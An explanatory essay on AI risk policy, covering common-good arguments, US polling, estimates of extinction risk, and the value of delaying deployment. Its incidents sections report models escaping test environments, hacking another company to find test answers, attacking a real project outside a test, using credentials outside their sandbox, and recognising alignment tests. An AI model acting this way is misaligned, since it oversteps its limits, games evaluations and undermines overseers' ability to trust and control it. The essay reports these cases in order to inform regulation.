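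Never building advanced AI could mean giving up much faster growth and far longer lives. In Jones's calculations, the acceptable one-time risk for such benefits ranges from under 1% to over 90%, depending on the assumptions. Most serious estimates of the danger fall within that range, so these calculations cannot settle whether to build advanced AI. The method gives much firmer support to short precautions that sacrifice little than to a permanent ban or a promise never to interfere.

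Even a minor precaution has to prevent more expected harm than it causes. If officials would release the model whatever the tests found, six weeks of testing would lead to 1,150 deaths without reducing the risk. Before ordering a delay, officials should be able to name a test result that would change their decision.

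## The case from the common good

An official can show that releasing a model is worth the risks without asking who should make that decision or who will hold the power the model brings. Defenders of the common good think these questions matter as much as the balance of risks and benefits.

### What the common good is

The best-known definition of the common good comes from *Gaudium et Spes* (1965), a statement by the Catholic bishops of the Second Vatican Council about the Church and modern life. They defined it as "the sum of those conditions of social life" that give groups and their members ready access to their own fulfilment. These conditions include food, shelter, education, work and privacy. The bishops also thought people had come to depend on one another across borders, so every group had to consider "the general welfare of the entire human family". On that view, a government could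 not approve a dangerous model merely because most of the danger fell on foreigners.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good* gives an account that does not depend on religion. In this account, citizens have a relationship with one another, somewhat like that of family members, which obliges them to maintain certain facilities that serve interests they all share. These facilities include courts, clean air, public schools and free speech.

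The common good differs from total welfare. Suppose an AI system would make nine million people $1,000 a year richer but eliminate 100,000 jobs that each pay $50,000 a year. The gains would be $9 billion and the losses $5 billion, so total income would rise by $4 billion. Someone who cares about the common good would also ask whether the people who lost their jobs could still find decent work and keep their place in the community. They might allow the system anyway if those who gained helped cover the losses. The philosopher Michael Walzer similarly argued that because coal miners' dangerous work serves the whole nation, the nation should pay for their health care and early retirement, and for research into mine safety.

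The common good also differs from what economists call a public good, which is something that people can use without using it up and that nobody can stop others from using. Published model weights come close, since one person's copy leaves everyone else's intact and the developer cannot take the copies back. A public good in this sense can be harmful, as published instructions for making a deadly virus would be. A university can be part of the common good without being a public good, since it turns applicants away.

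Philosophers in this tradition care about motives too. During the Watergate scandal, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the prosecutor who was investigating him. Richardson resigned instead, though it did his career some harm. An AI executive who discovers a dangerous flaw the day before a profitable launch could face a similar choice, and no system of fines and bonuses will always make honesty profitable. However, regulators can't inspect motives, and they still need rules for executives who don't share Richardson's motives.

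### Leo XIV on private power

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026, is the fullest recent statement of what the common good requires of AI. An encyclical is a formal letter of Church teaching, and Leo addressed this one to everyone of goodwill as well as to Catholics. It appeared 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, in which Pope Leo XIII responded to the upheavals of the industrial age.

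Leo's main worry is who controls the technology. Governments used to guide much innovation, he writes, but private companies now hold most of the data, platforms and computing power, and some have more resources than many states. The companies decide who gets access and on what terms. When a few companies hold this much power, the public has trouble seeing how they use it, let alone correcting them.

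Leo applies the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, which holds that people should make decisions as close as possible to those affected, and that higher authorities should support smaller groups without taking over from them. People often use this principle against an overbearing state, but Leo argues that in digital life the highest level is the large technology company. If a school builds its lessons around an AI tutor and the developer changes the tutor's behaviour overnight, the school loses control of something that was properly its own. He wants independent checks, transparent algorithms, fair access to data and ways to appeal.

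Leo accepts that, even under subsidiarity, the state must step in when the common good requires it. A town can reasonably decide whether its teachers use chatbots, but it has no control over a model that helps someone on another continent attack its hospital. For dangers of that size, the most local authority that can protect people is a national government or an international body.

Leo also asks for clear responsibility at every stage, from the people who design a system to those who rely on it for a decision. Someone must be able to justify the decision and repair any harm. Suppose a bank's AI refuses a loan. If the bank blames the software and the developer blames the bank's data, the applicant has nobody to argue with. Leo thinks this is worse than an ordinary mistake because the refusal looks neutral, which makes it hard to challenge.

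He calls for slower adoption at times, which he describes as "an exercise of responsible care for the human family". He argues that laws, institutions and public understanding develop more slowly than the technology. Slowing adoption for this reason differs from waiting for a model to pass a test, because a model could pass every test while the courts still didn't know who was liable for what it did.

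### Whose values?

Many AI researchers work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values. Leo thinks even success would be "not enough if that morality is determined by a few". A company's moral views would become the "invisible infrastructure" of a system that millions of people use without having had a say in its values. He wants the public to be able to debate those values openly.

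In one 2023 experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. This shows that a developer can use public views in training. But Anthropic decided whom to ask and what to do with the answers, so the public could only advise.

Leo writes in the encyclical that people must "disarm" AI. He means keeping it out of weapons, but also ending the race for ever more powerful systems, which companies run for profit and governments for geopolitical advantage, and rejecting the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern". That objection would apply as much to a state that ruled through AI as to a company.

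Leo is much less clear about how to do it. When he discusses disarming AI, he sets no limit on computing power and does not say which body should enforce one. He also asks for religious institutions to have a voice in these decisions, which would give his own Church more influence. Regulators can take a good list of questions from the encyclical, but they will have to look elsewhere for rules.

### Limits that don't depend on the odds

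If everyone knew that a model would never cause a catastrophe, the freedom-first view, expected value, the worst-case rule and the regret rule would all favour releasing it. Leo's concerns would remain, because even a perfectly reliable model could let one company decide what a billion people read or which of them get jobs.

Leo's case for limits rests mainly on dignity and concentrated power, not on an estimate of the chance of extinction, and he warns against "unfounded fears" as well as "naïve enthusiasms". For Leo, dignity is the worth every person has simply by existing, whatever they achieve or produce. He objects to justifying "necessary sacrifices" by the vulnerable in the name of progress. Someone who shares this view could make a similar complaint about Jones's calculations, in which a society might accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for 40 years of rapid growth,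 because many of the people bearing that risk would never have agreed to it.

This view is useful to a regulator, who can require a company to explain its decisions without first settling how likely a disaster is. It is less useful for deciding how long to delay a medical model, because both the patients who would die during six weeks of testing and the people the testing might protect have dignity. The view does give a reason to prevent extinction, which would end the common good altogether. But it gives no method for comparing a small chance of extinction with a certain loss today, so officials would still have to weigh the two themselves.

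### Restriction and access together

The common good can support tighter control of AI companies and wider access to what they make. Leo includes algorithms, patents and data among the goods that God intended for everyone. He accepts private property but thinks owners have duties to society, and he suggests managing data as a shared resource. He also wants everyone to have access to AI technologies and the education needed to use them.

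This puts him at odds with both camps in the debate over releases. Thierer would welcome wider access but not public control of data. A supporter of strict precaution would welcome the slower pace but worry about giving everyone a powerful tool. When the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, those who put freedom first objected that the government had interfered, while those who favoured precaution defended the request because the model might be dangerous. A defender of the common good would ask who chose the partners, and whether a public hospital in a poor country could get its software checked as well as an American bank could.

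People who argue from the common good might support a ban on superintelligence but oppose one that left today's leading companies with a permanent monopoly on less capable AI.

The two aims can conflict, most obviously over open weights, which make a model more widely available than anything else does but also spread its dangers. Part of the answer is to share a model's benefits without sharing the model. A hospital doesn't need a model that can find security flaws if someone else uses the model and sends the hospital the repairs. But the hospital then depends on whoever holds the model. Leo wants to avoid that kind of dependence, and his principles identify this conflict but don't resolve it.

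### A say for the people affected

The secular version of this argument starts from the claim that people who must live with a technology should share in setting its limits. Joshua Cohen, a political philosopher, argues that citizens who make binding decisions together owe one another reasons that each could reasonably accept as an equal. This standard excludes reasons such as "This would be good for my company." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more practical argument, that democratic decisions are more likely to serve common interests when participants are honestly trying to find out what would serve them.

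Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried something like this in the 1970s. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms. Some scientists feared dangerous microbes might escape. In 1976 the city council suspended the riskier experiments for several months and appointed a panel of residents, none of whom did such research, to hear both sides. Early the next year the panel recommended that the work go ahead under rules somewhat stricter than the federal ones, and the council agreed. The residents had learned enough to reach a sensible compromise, and the delay was short.

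A frontier model is a harder case because the people affected don't all live in one city. The philosopher Robert Goodin has pointed out that if everyone a decision might affect should have a say in it, almost everyone should have a say in almost everything. Extinction would affect everyone. No world electorate exists, so people would have to take part through governments, some of which don't represent them. Secrecy is another difficulty, since a panel cannot publish the details of a dangerous capability while it debates whether to allow it.

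### What the American public wants

Polls can show whether current policy is far from what people want, although they can't show that the public is right. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 American adults, conducted on 24–28 September with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States. Among Democrats, 76% held this view, as did 54% of Republicans, though the Republican majority is less certain because the margin of error is wider for a smaller group. According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), 27% answered "about right" and 8% "too slow".

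Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey that included a "not sure" option, which 16% chose. 63% still said "too quickly", but only 19% said the pace was right and 2% said "too slowly". The Pew and AP-NORC surveys were seven months apart, so opinion may have changed. Even so, the worried majority seems fairly stable, and some people who seemed content in the AP-NORC survey may have been unsure.

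The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September, asked about extinction more directly. It found 38% "very concerned" and 35% "somewhat concerned" that future AI systems could threaten human survival. People can be somewhat concerned about a possible threat without expecting it to happen, so the combined 73% does not mean that most Americans expect a catastrophe. Given four options for what AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

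Support for regulation depends partly on what the poll question weighs it against. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development". The question mentioned a delay but not what people might lose because of it. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 59% chose strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25% chose minimal regulation to promote innovation. Neither poll required respondents to say how many deaths from disease they would accept in return for slower development.

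The public also distrusts the people who would be in charge. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Labow reports that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, more than chose either one. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, Americans preferred that scientific organisations and government regulators, rather than AI companies, determine how advanced AI develops. They favoured outside control, though by experts more than by ordinary citizens.

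Leo himself gives a reason not to rely too heavily on such figures. He warns that rulers might deny basic rights after winning "an apparent consensus from populations that are frightened or manipulated". Opinion can also become partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried about this in 2023. The liberal figure has since risen to 61%, while the conservative figure is 44%. These surveys also covered only Americans, so they don't measure what people in other countries want.

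### When people disagree about the good

Liberals object that a modern society contains many ideas of a good life, and that a government shouldn't impose one of them. Parts of the encyclical show why they worry. Leo thinks people often mature through illness, old age and other limits, although he also thinks it right to relieve suffering. He criticises transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits. One transhumanist, Max More, would see a doubled lifespan as an enormous gain. A regulator who held back a life-extending treatment in the belief that ageing is good for the soul would be imposing a contested view on people who might die without the treatment.

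The objection is much weaker against a modest version of the common good. The liberal philosopher John Rawls used the term for conditions that serve every citizen whatever they want from life, such as equal basic liberties and a fair chance at good jobs. Atheists and believers both need working hospitals and honest courts, and both need humanity to survive. A regulator can protect these things without deciding whether an AI companion is a real friend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a reply for harder cases, in which citizens keep the common good open to debate. That seems right for public discussion, but a company needs to know what the law requires before the debate is settled.

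A more practical worry is that officials will invoke the common good to silence critics or help their friends. They can claim that almost any policy serves everyone. As Rawls noted, no political party admits to pressing for a law that would harm a recognised social group. In January 2020 police in Wuhan made the doctor Li Wenliang sign a letter stating that his warnings about a new virus had disturbed the social order. Officials could treat a researcher who exposes a flaw in a national AI champion the same way, which would make the public less safe.

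The USCCB's *Catechism of the Catholic Church* holds that authorities acting in the name of the common good must respect people's fundamental rights. Secular accounts often count free speech as part of the common good, so an official who silences a critic in its name damages it. These principles are sound, but an official acting in bad faith can recite them too, and they protect people only where courts and legislatures can enforce them.

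### Present harms and extinction

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers, who had earlier written a well-known critique of language models, replied that the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored harms that were already happening, such as the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Critics like them argue that talk of extinction flatters AI companies by making their products sound almost magical, and draws attention away from the people those products already hurt.

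Leo shares many of these concerns. He writes about the hidden workers behind AI systems and about software that denies people jobs, credit or public services. The critics are right that lawmakers have limited time, and that an agency spending its whole budget on superintelligence would have no one left to investigate a biased hiring system.

However, there is only weak evidence that alarm about extinction makes the public care less about other harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea in "Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms" (2025), using survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about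 AI agents doing so on their own. Neither result shows how legislators or funders divide their attention, which is the more important part of the critics' complaint.

Some measures help with both kinds of harm. A law that requires companies to report serious incidents and protects employees who speak up could expose discriminatory systems as well as dangerous ones. Other measures require a trade-off between the two. Restricting frontier development to a few closely supervised laboratories might reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it would also concentrate power in the way that Leo and the critics fear. Whether that is worthwhile depends heavily on how large the risk of catastrophe is, and the idea of the common good provides no way to measure it.

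## How much is known about the size of the risk

Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, often called "P(doom)", range from about zero to 99%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, attributes the lowest estimate to the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the highest to Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist. Individual guesses like these are of little use to a regulator, so researchers have surveyed larger groups.

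Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023 who had recently published in a leading AI journal or conference. A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", who have training and a strong record in predicting events such as elections and wars. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor quote the tournament's results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology.

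Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) sets out newer estimates that accompany *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040.

| Who gave the estimate | What they estimated | Main figure | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", at any time | Median 5% | Mean 16.2% |
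| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% | Middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% | Top quarter at 1% or more |
| Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, 2026 | Takeover by AI with goals its makers did not intend, if companies race at nearly full speed | 75% | 45% to 90% among the project's authors |

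The 75% figure is Lifland's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover in one scenario. In it, companies race ahead from early 2029 while spending as little as 1% of their resources on safety, and get from AI that automates coding to AI capable of seizing power in about a year. Lifland gave this race only a 25% chance of happening, so on these figures it adds about 19 percentage points to the overall risk.

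Lifland was "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. The AI Futures Project is also trying to persuade governments to slow down, and a frightening estimate of the risk of not slowing down helps its case.

### Why the answers differ so widely

Small changes in a question can change the answers considerably. Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 researchers the question in the table, and the median answer was 5%. They asked another group about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the median was 10%. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent, but the second wording probably made a particular disaster easier to imagine. A third group considered only the next 100 years,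 and its median was 5%, the same as with no time limit.

The answers about timing were even stranger. Researchers on the whole gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task within 17 years when the survey named a probability and asked for a year, but within 34 years when it named a year and asked for a probability. They also expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

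The choice of average matters too. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%. High answers from a minority likewise made the mean in this survey three times the median. An official who quotes the mean gives a lot of weight to that minority, whose degree of worry doesn't affect the median.

The estimates also vary because of who answers. Only about 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar question.

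Field surveyed 111 experts and found that their views fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people could switch off if it misbehaved, while the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. The less worried experts tended to know less about safety research. Across the whole sample, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that staying switched on and gathering resources would be useful to systems with very different goals.

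Field suggests that better communication should start with these concepts. But the survey can't show that learning them makes people worried, since worried people have more reason to read about them. The safety researchers knew less about some technical parts of machine learning. The survey included only about ten of them, most from a single fellowship programme.

Eight weeks of discussion did little to close the gap between sceptics and concerned experts. After its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought the two groups together to read and debate each other's best arguments. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the median concerned expert's went from 25% to 20%. Staff at the project's funder and people in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned experts, so they aren't a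 representative sample. The institute traced much of the disagreement to broader views about how the world works, such as how quickly societies change.

### Forecasts that reality can check

Nobody can check the accuracy of a forecast of extinction, but some of the same people have made testable predictions about AI's abilities. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had solved the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow, less than three years after the survey.

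The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports predictions of how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluator METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

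Forecasters can also predict progress too early. When the AI Futures Project graded its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, it found that progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

The institute's update found that both panels expected more from AI than they had nine months earlier, though it did not ask about extinction. On average, experts gave an 11% chance that by 2040 AI would matter as much as the rise of humans, the top level on the scale, and superforecasters gave 8.5%. A larger effect need not be harmful, and most of both panels expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years. In the 2023 survey, 68% of researchers likewise thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group put the chance of something as bad as extinction at 5% or more.

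The forecasters' record gives some reason to expect AI abilities to arrive sooner than the typical expert thinks, but it provides very little evidence about whether people will be able to control the systems that have them.

### The argument that no number is good enough

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all these estimates of extinction risk. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways (induction, deduction or a record of good judgment) and that none of them works for AI.

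Induction means reasoning from similar past events, as an insurer does with old claims. Statisticians call those events a reference class. Forecasters have tried several reference classes for an AI catastrophe, including extinct animals, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people at once. They can't tell from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. titotal considers using deaths caused by AI so far in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. There are too few deaths to show a trend, and any trend would describe today's systems, not the future ones that people worry about.

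Deduction starts from a theory of how something works. It helps in estimating the risk from asteroids, because astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must do as many calculations as a brain. Even if they are right, their estimates don't help predict whether people could control it.

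The remaining basis for estimating the risk is judgment. The tournament's participants had to explain their estimates, and Narayanan and Kapoor considered the explanations no better founded than ordinary speculation. In one explanation, an AI cools the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally kills everyone.

A good forecasting record doesn't help much either, because being right about elections is poor evidence of being right about extinction. Forecasters who exaggerate rare dangers are also very hard to catch, so someone who says 1% when the truth is one in a million can keep an excellent reputation. Narayanan and Kapoor compare two forecasters who know the true odds of everything, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million predictions to show reliably that the other was better.

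They suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to forecast it. They set aside reasons the figures might be too low, because they think those who want to restrict other people's freedom must carry the burden of proof. This is a claim about political legitimacy. A government that limits what people may build owes them a better reason than a panel's guess that the risk is 3%.

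### Declining to estimate is also a bet

Narayanan and Kapoor are persuasive about the numbers. No regulator should treat 3% and 0.38% as measurements, or set a policy that would be right at one figure and wrong at the other. They are less persuasive when they infer from this that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their site, then called AI Snake Oil, asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk.

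A government that leaves AI alone because every estimate is unreliable is acting as if the danger is small. It may be right, but the lack of a good estimate isn't evidence that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. Englander replied that policies should also help if the risk is high. Requiring companies to report accidents easily meets Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, but it would do little about a system that could take over within a year of its first serious accident.

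*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends probabilities because they hold people to account. Over many predictions, someone who gives figures such as 20% can be shown to be wrong, which can't happen to someone who only calls dangers "significant". Metaculus has an interest in people using forecasts, and this defence works much better for next year's AI abilities than for extinction. But stating numbers exposes disagreements that vague words hide. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist with an estimate of 15%, while Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that word for people whose estimates are about a thousand times lower.

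Another reader of their essay raised a problem that both sides tend to overlook. The danger from asteroids can be estimated without considering what people might do to deflect one, but an estimate for AI has to include people's actions, because they build the systems and will also try to make them safe. A low P(doom) may therefore mean that the danger is small, or that the forecaster expects governments to deal with it.

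A regulator needs to know how much an action would change the risk. Lifland's estimates allow that comparison, with a 75% chance of AI takeover in a race and 28% under a verified international slowdown, but they are no better grounded than anyone else's.

### What the systems have already done

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, is the broadest collection of evidence that doesn't depend on forecasts. It reports that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons. But a beginner who knows the right procedure may still be unable to carry it out in a laboratory, and even a terrible epidemic would probably leave most of humanity alive. The report's experts could not agree on how likely loss of control was, and its evidence predates the most striking events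 of 2026.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and it limited access to selected organisations so they could fix flaws first. Because such claims also help advertise a model, an outside test is stronger evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave the model a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. It was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

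This is good evidence that AI can now do much of a skilled attacker's work. However, nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result doesn't show how the model would fare against an alert security team. To cause extinction, an attacker would also have to turn break-ins into physical harm on a global scale, and keep it up while billions of people tried to stop it. Nobody has shown whether an AI system could do that.

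Mythos Preview did what its users asked, but in two later incidents models went further than anyone intended, which makes those incidents more relevant to loss of control. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes one in which an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment, then hacked a separate company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to its test.

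The other took place in July, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute. Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access and was running without its usual cyber safeguards, attacked a real software project outside the test. The institute, which had its own reputation to protect, said no harm resulted. It later replayed the situation and described this work in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make an attack less likely. Yet when researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful.

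These incidents show that a model which can tell right from wrong in conversation doesn't always act accordingly, and that it can cross important boundaries in pursuit of a trivial goal. They don't show a model with lasting ambitions, since both models were trying to complete a task that people had set. People also found out what had happened and could stop it. The facts fit both a worried expert's view that these are the early stages of something much worse and a sceptic's view that the tests were badly secured.

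### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly recognise tests, as Bengio and colleagues warned. This makes thorough testing, the easiest way to settle whether a new model ever behaves like that, less reliable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test.

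This makes good results hard to interpret. Help Net Security reported in November that Mythos 5.2 had used files or passwords from outside its test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic may have fixed most of the problem, or the newer model may have been better at noticing it was being watched, since it also voiced that suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. The same doubt applies to the replays of the July incident, in which newer models attacked less often but mentioned being tested more often.

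In the worst case, a dangerous model would behave perfectly in every test it recognised. Suppose officials think there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would recognise 96% of tests. If the model passes a test, the chance that it is dangerous falls only from 1% to about 0.96%, so officials learn almost nothing from the result.

A model that suspects a test may still behave as it would anywhere else, so the 96% figure measures suspicion, not deceit. A failed test is still informative, because a model has little reason to fake bad behaviour. Testers can also make their scenarios more realistic. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity linked to recognising tests, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. This suggests that recognising a test does affect how a model behaves, and that researchers can study the effect.

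Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks it could become much worse. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, summarised in Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he warned of "hidden failures" that come to light only when it is too late, because a clever enough system would conceal its aims until it no longer needed to. He thinks that AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. The argument is coherent, but if good behaviour may be a disguise, no amount of it can count against the theory. Anyone who relies on the theory should say what other evidence would count against it.

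Few outsiders check the existing evidence. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie was the only rater, but even allowing for chance, the share of alignment papers that cite such a check is probably below 28%. Nine of the ten papers discussed their own limitations.

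### Acting too early or too late

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a rule made early may prevent nothing and one made later may come too late. The dilemma is especially hard to resolve when the evidence is this ambiguous.

An AI rule written too early can easily apply to the wrong models. Several early proposals singled out models by the amount of computing power used to train them. Companies then learned to improve their models by letting them do more calculation while answering a question, which a training threshold doesn't count. A law that kept the old measure would miss some dangerous models and still cover harmless ones.

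The risk of waiting to regulate AI depends on how fast its abilities grow. Suppose the length of task that AI can handle doubles every six months, and a law takes two years to pass and come into force. If legislators start work when models can handle three-hour tasks, the law will first apply to models that can handle 48-hour tasks. Legislators who wait to see a dangerous ability before they start will always have laws based on models that are two years old.

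Regulators can reduce the problem by agreeing on the response before the evidence arrives. A law could require developers to add certain safeguards before releasing any model that shows a certain ability in testing. Companies would then face no burden while the danger remains hypothetical, and officials wouldn't have to start drafting rules when it becomes real. But this depends on tests that reliably detect the ability, and a model that recognises a test could hide what it can do. Officials would therefore also need other evidence, such as accident reports and companies' internal records.

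Gathering evidence is a policy that makes sense for both sceptics and worried experts. But some evidence might appear only when a disaster happens, so governments still have to choose whether they would rather risk restricting AI too much or too little.

### What would change a fair-minded person's view

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its sceptics and concerned experts to name events, mostly before 2030, that would change their minds. One of the best was a report by METR or a similar evaluator that a model could copy itself, obtain money and computing power, and avoid being shut down. But the institute estimated that learning whether such a report would appear would close only a small part of the gap between the groups.

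Sceptics should give the most weight to behaviour that a badly designed test can't explain. One example would be a model in ordinary use that worked for weeks, across many separate tasks, towards a goal nobody had given it, and hid this from the people in charge. The evidence would be stronger if several companies' models did this, and if independent researchers could reproduce it. Sceptics who expect society to absorb AI slowly should also take notice if AI systems began to run AI research with little human help and progress sped up sharply as a result.

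Worried experts should be reassured if researchers became good at finding hidden goals in AI models. One team could secretly train a model to pursue a goal, and other teams could try to discover it by examining the model's internal workings. If they nearly always succeeded, even with very capable models trained to resist detection, then finding no hidden goal in a new model would be evidence that it had none, whether or not the model could detect that it was being tested. Another reassuring sign would be several years in which AI agents did increasingly important work while serious incidents became rarer in both tests and real use.

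If AI abilities levelled off for several years despite heavy investment, both sides would have reason to think superintelligence was more distant, and governments would have longer to gather evidence before they had to decide.

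## What slowing development would buy and cost

Governments that want more time to gather evidence could make companies slow down, rather than hope that AI progress levels off. Slowing down would delay the benefits of AI, including treatments that would then come too late for some patients. How much it would help depends on what people do with the extra time.

### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the decision to develop wild land that nobody could restore afterwards. They showed that if people will know more later, being able to decide later has a value of its own, and developing the land now destroys that value. A comparison that ignores this makes irreversible choices look better than they are.

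The invented figures for releasing a model show how this works. Release gains 10 if the model is safe and loses 1,000 if it is dangerous. Suppose the chance of danger is 0.5%, which is below the break-even point of about 1%:

release now = 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 4.95

Now suppose the regulator can wait for a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and never fails a safe one. Waiting costs a tenth of the gain, which leaves 9, and the regulator releases the model only if it passes:

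wait and test = 0.995 × 9 − 0.005 × 0.2 × 1,000 ≈ 7.96

Waiting is worth about 3 units more than immediate release, which was already worthwhile. The whole advantage comes from the test, since a delay without one would be worth just 3.96. If the test caught only about 20% of dangerous models, waiting would be no better than releasing now. The regulator would also do better to release at once if the test failed more than about a third of safe models. As with Kaivanto's amber light, testing is worthwhile only within a range of starting risks, here from about one in 800 to about one in 25.

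Delay can also give engineers time to make the model safer. If they halved the chance of danger during the same delay, waiting would be worth about 6.48 without any test.

Winter and Bullock want governments to build up the ability to regulate AI before they know whether they need it, which would keep their options open without slowing development. This approach gives up little, but it helps only if officials are ready before the danger arrives.

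### Learning by waiting or by using

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that could speed up growth in every industry but might turn out to be harmful. In their model, a disaster reveals the harm, and some industries then can't go back to the old technology. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. Suppose they start with a 20% chance that the technology is harmful, and a harmful technology has a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year. After ten years without a disaster, that 20% falls to about 8%.

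The best plan is to adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, and add others as confidence grows. When the possible damage is large, it can be better to adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly, because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it. If its benefits will keep growing quickly for a long time, a short delay also loses only a small part of them.

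Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt a new technology too quickly when other people bear part of the damage. Taxes set separately for each industry would correct this. If those are impractical, a government can keep the technology out of the industries where it is most dangerous until the risk has fallen.
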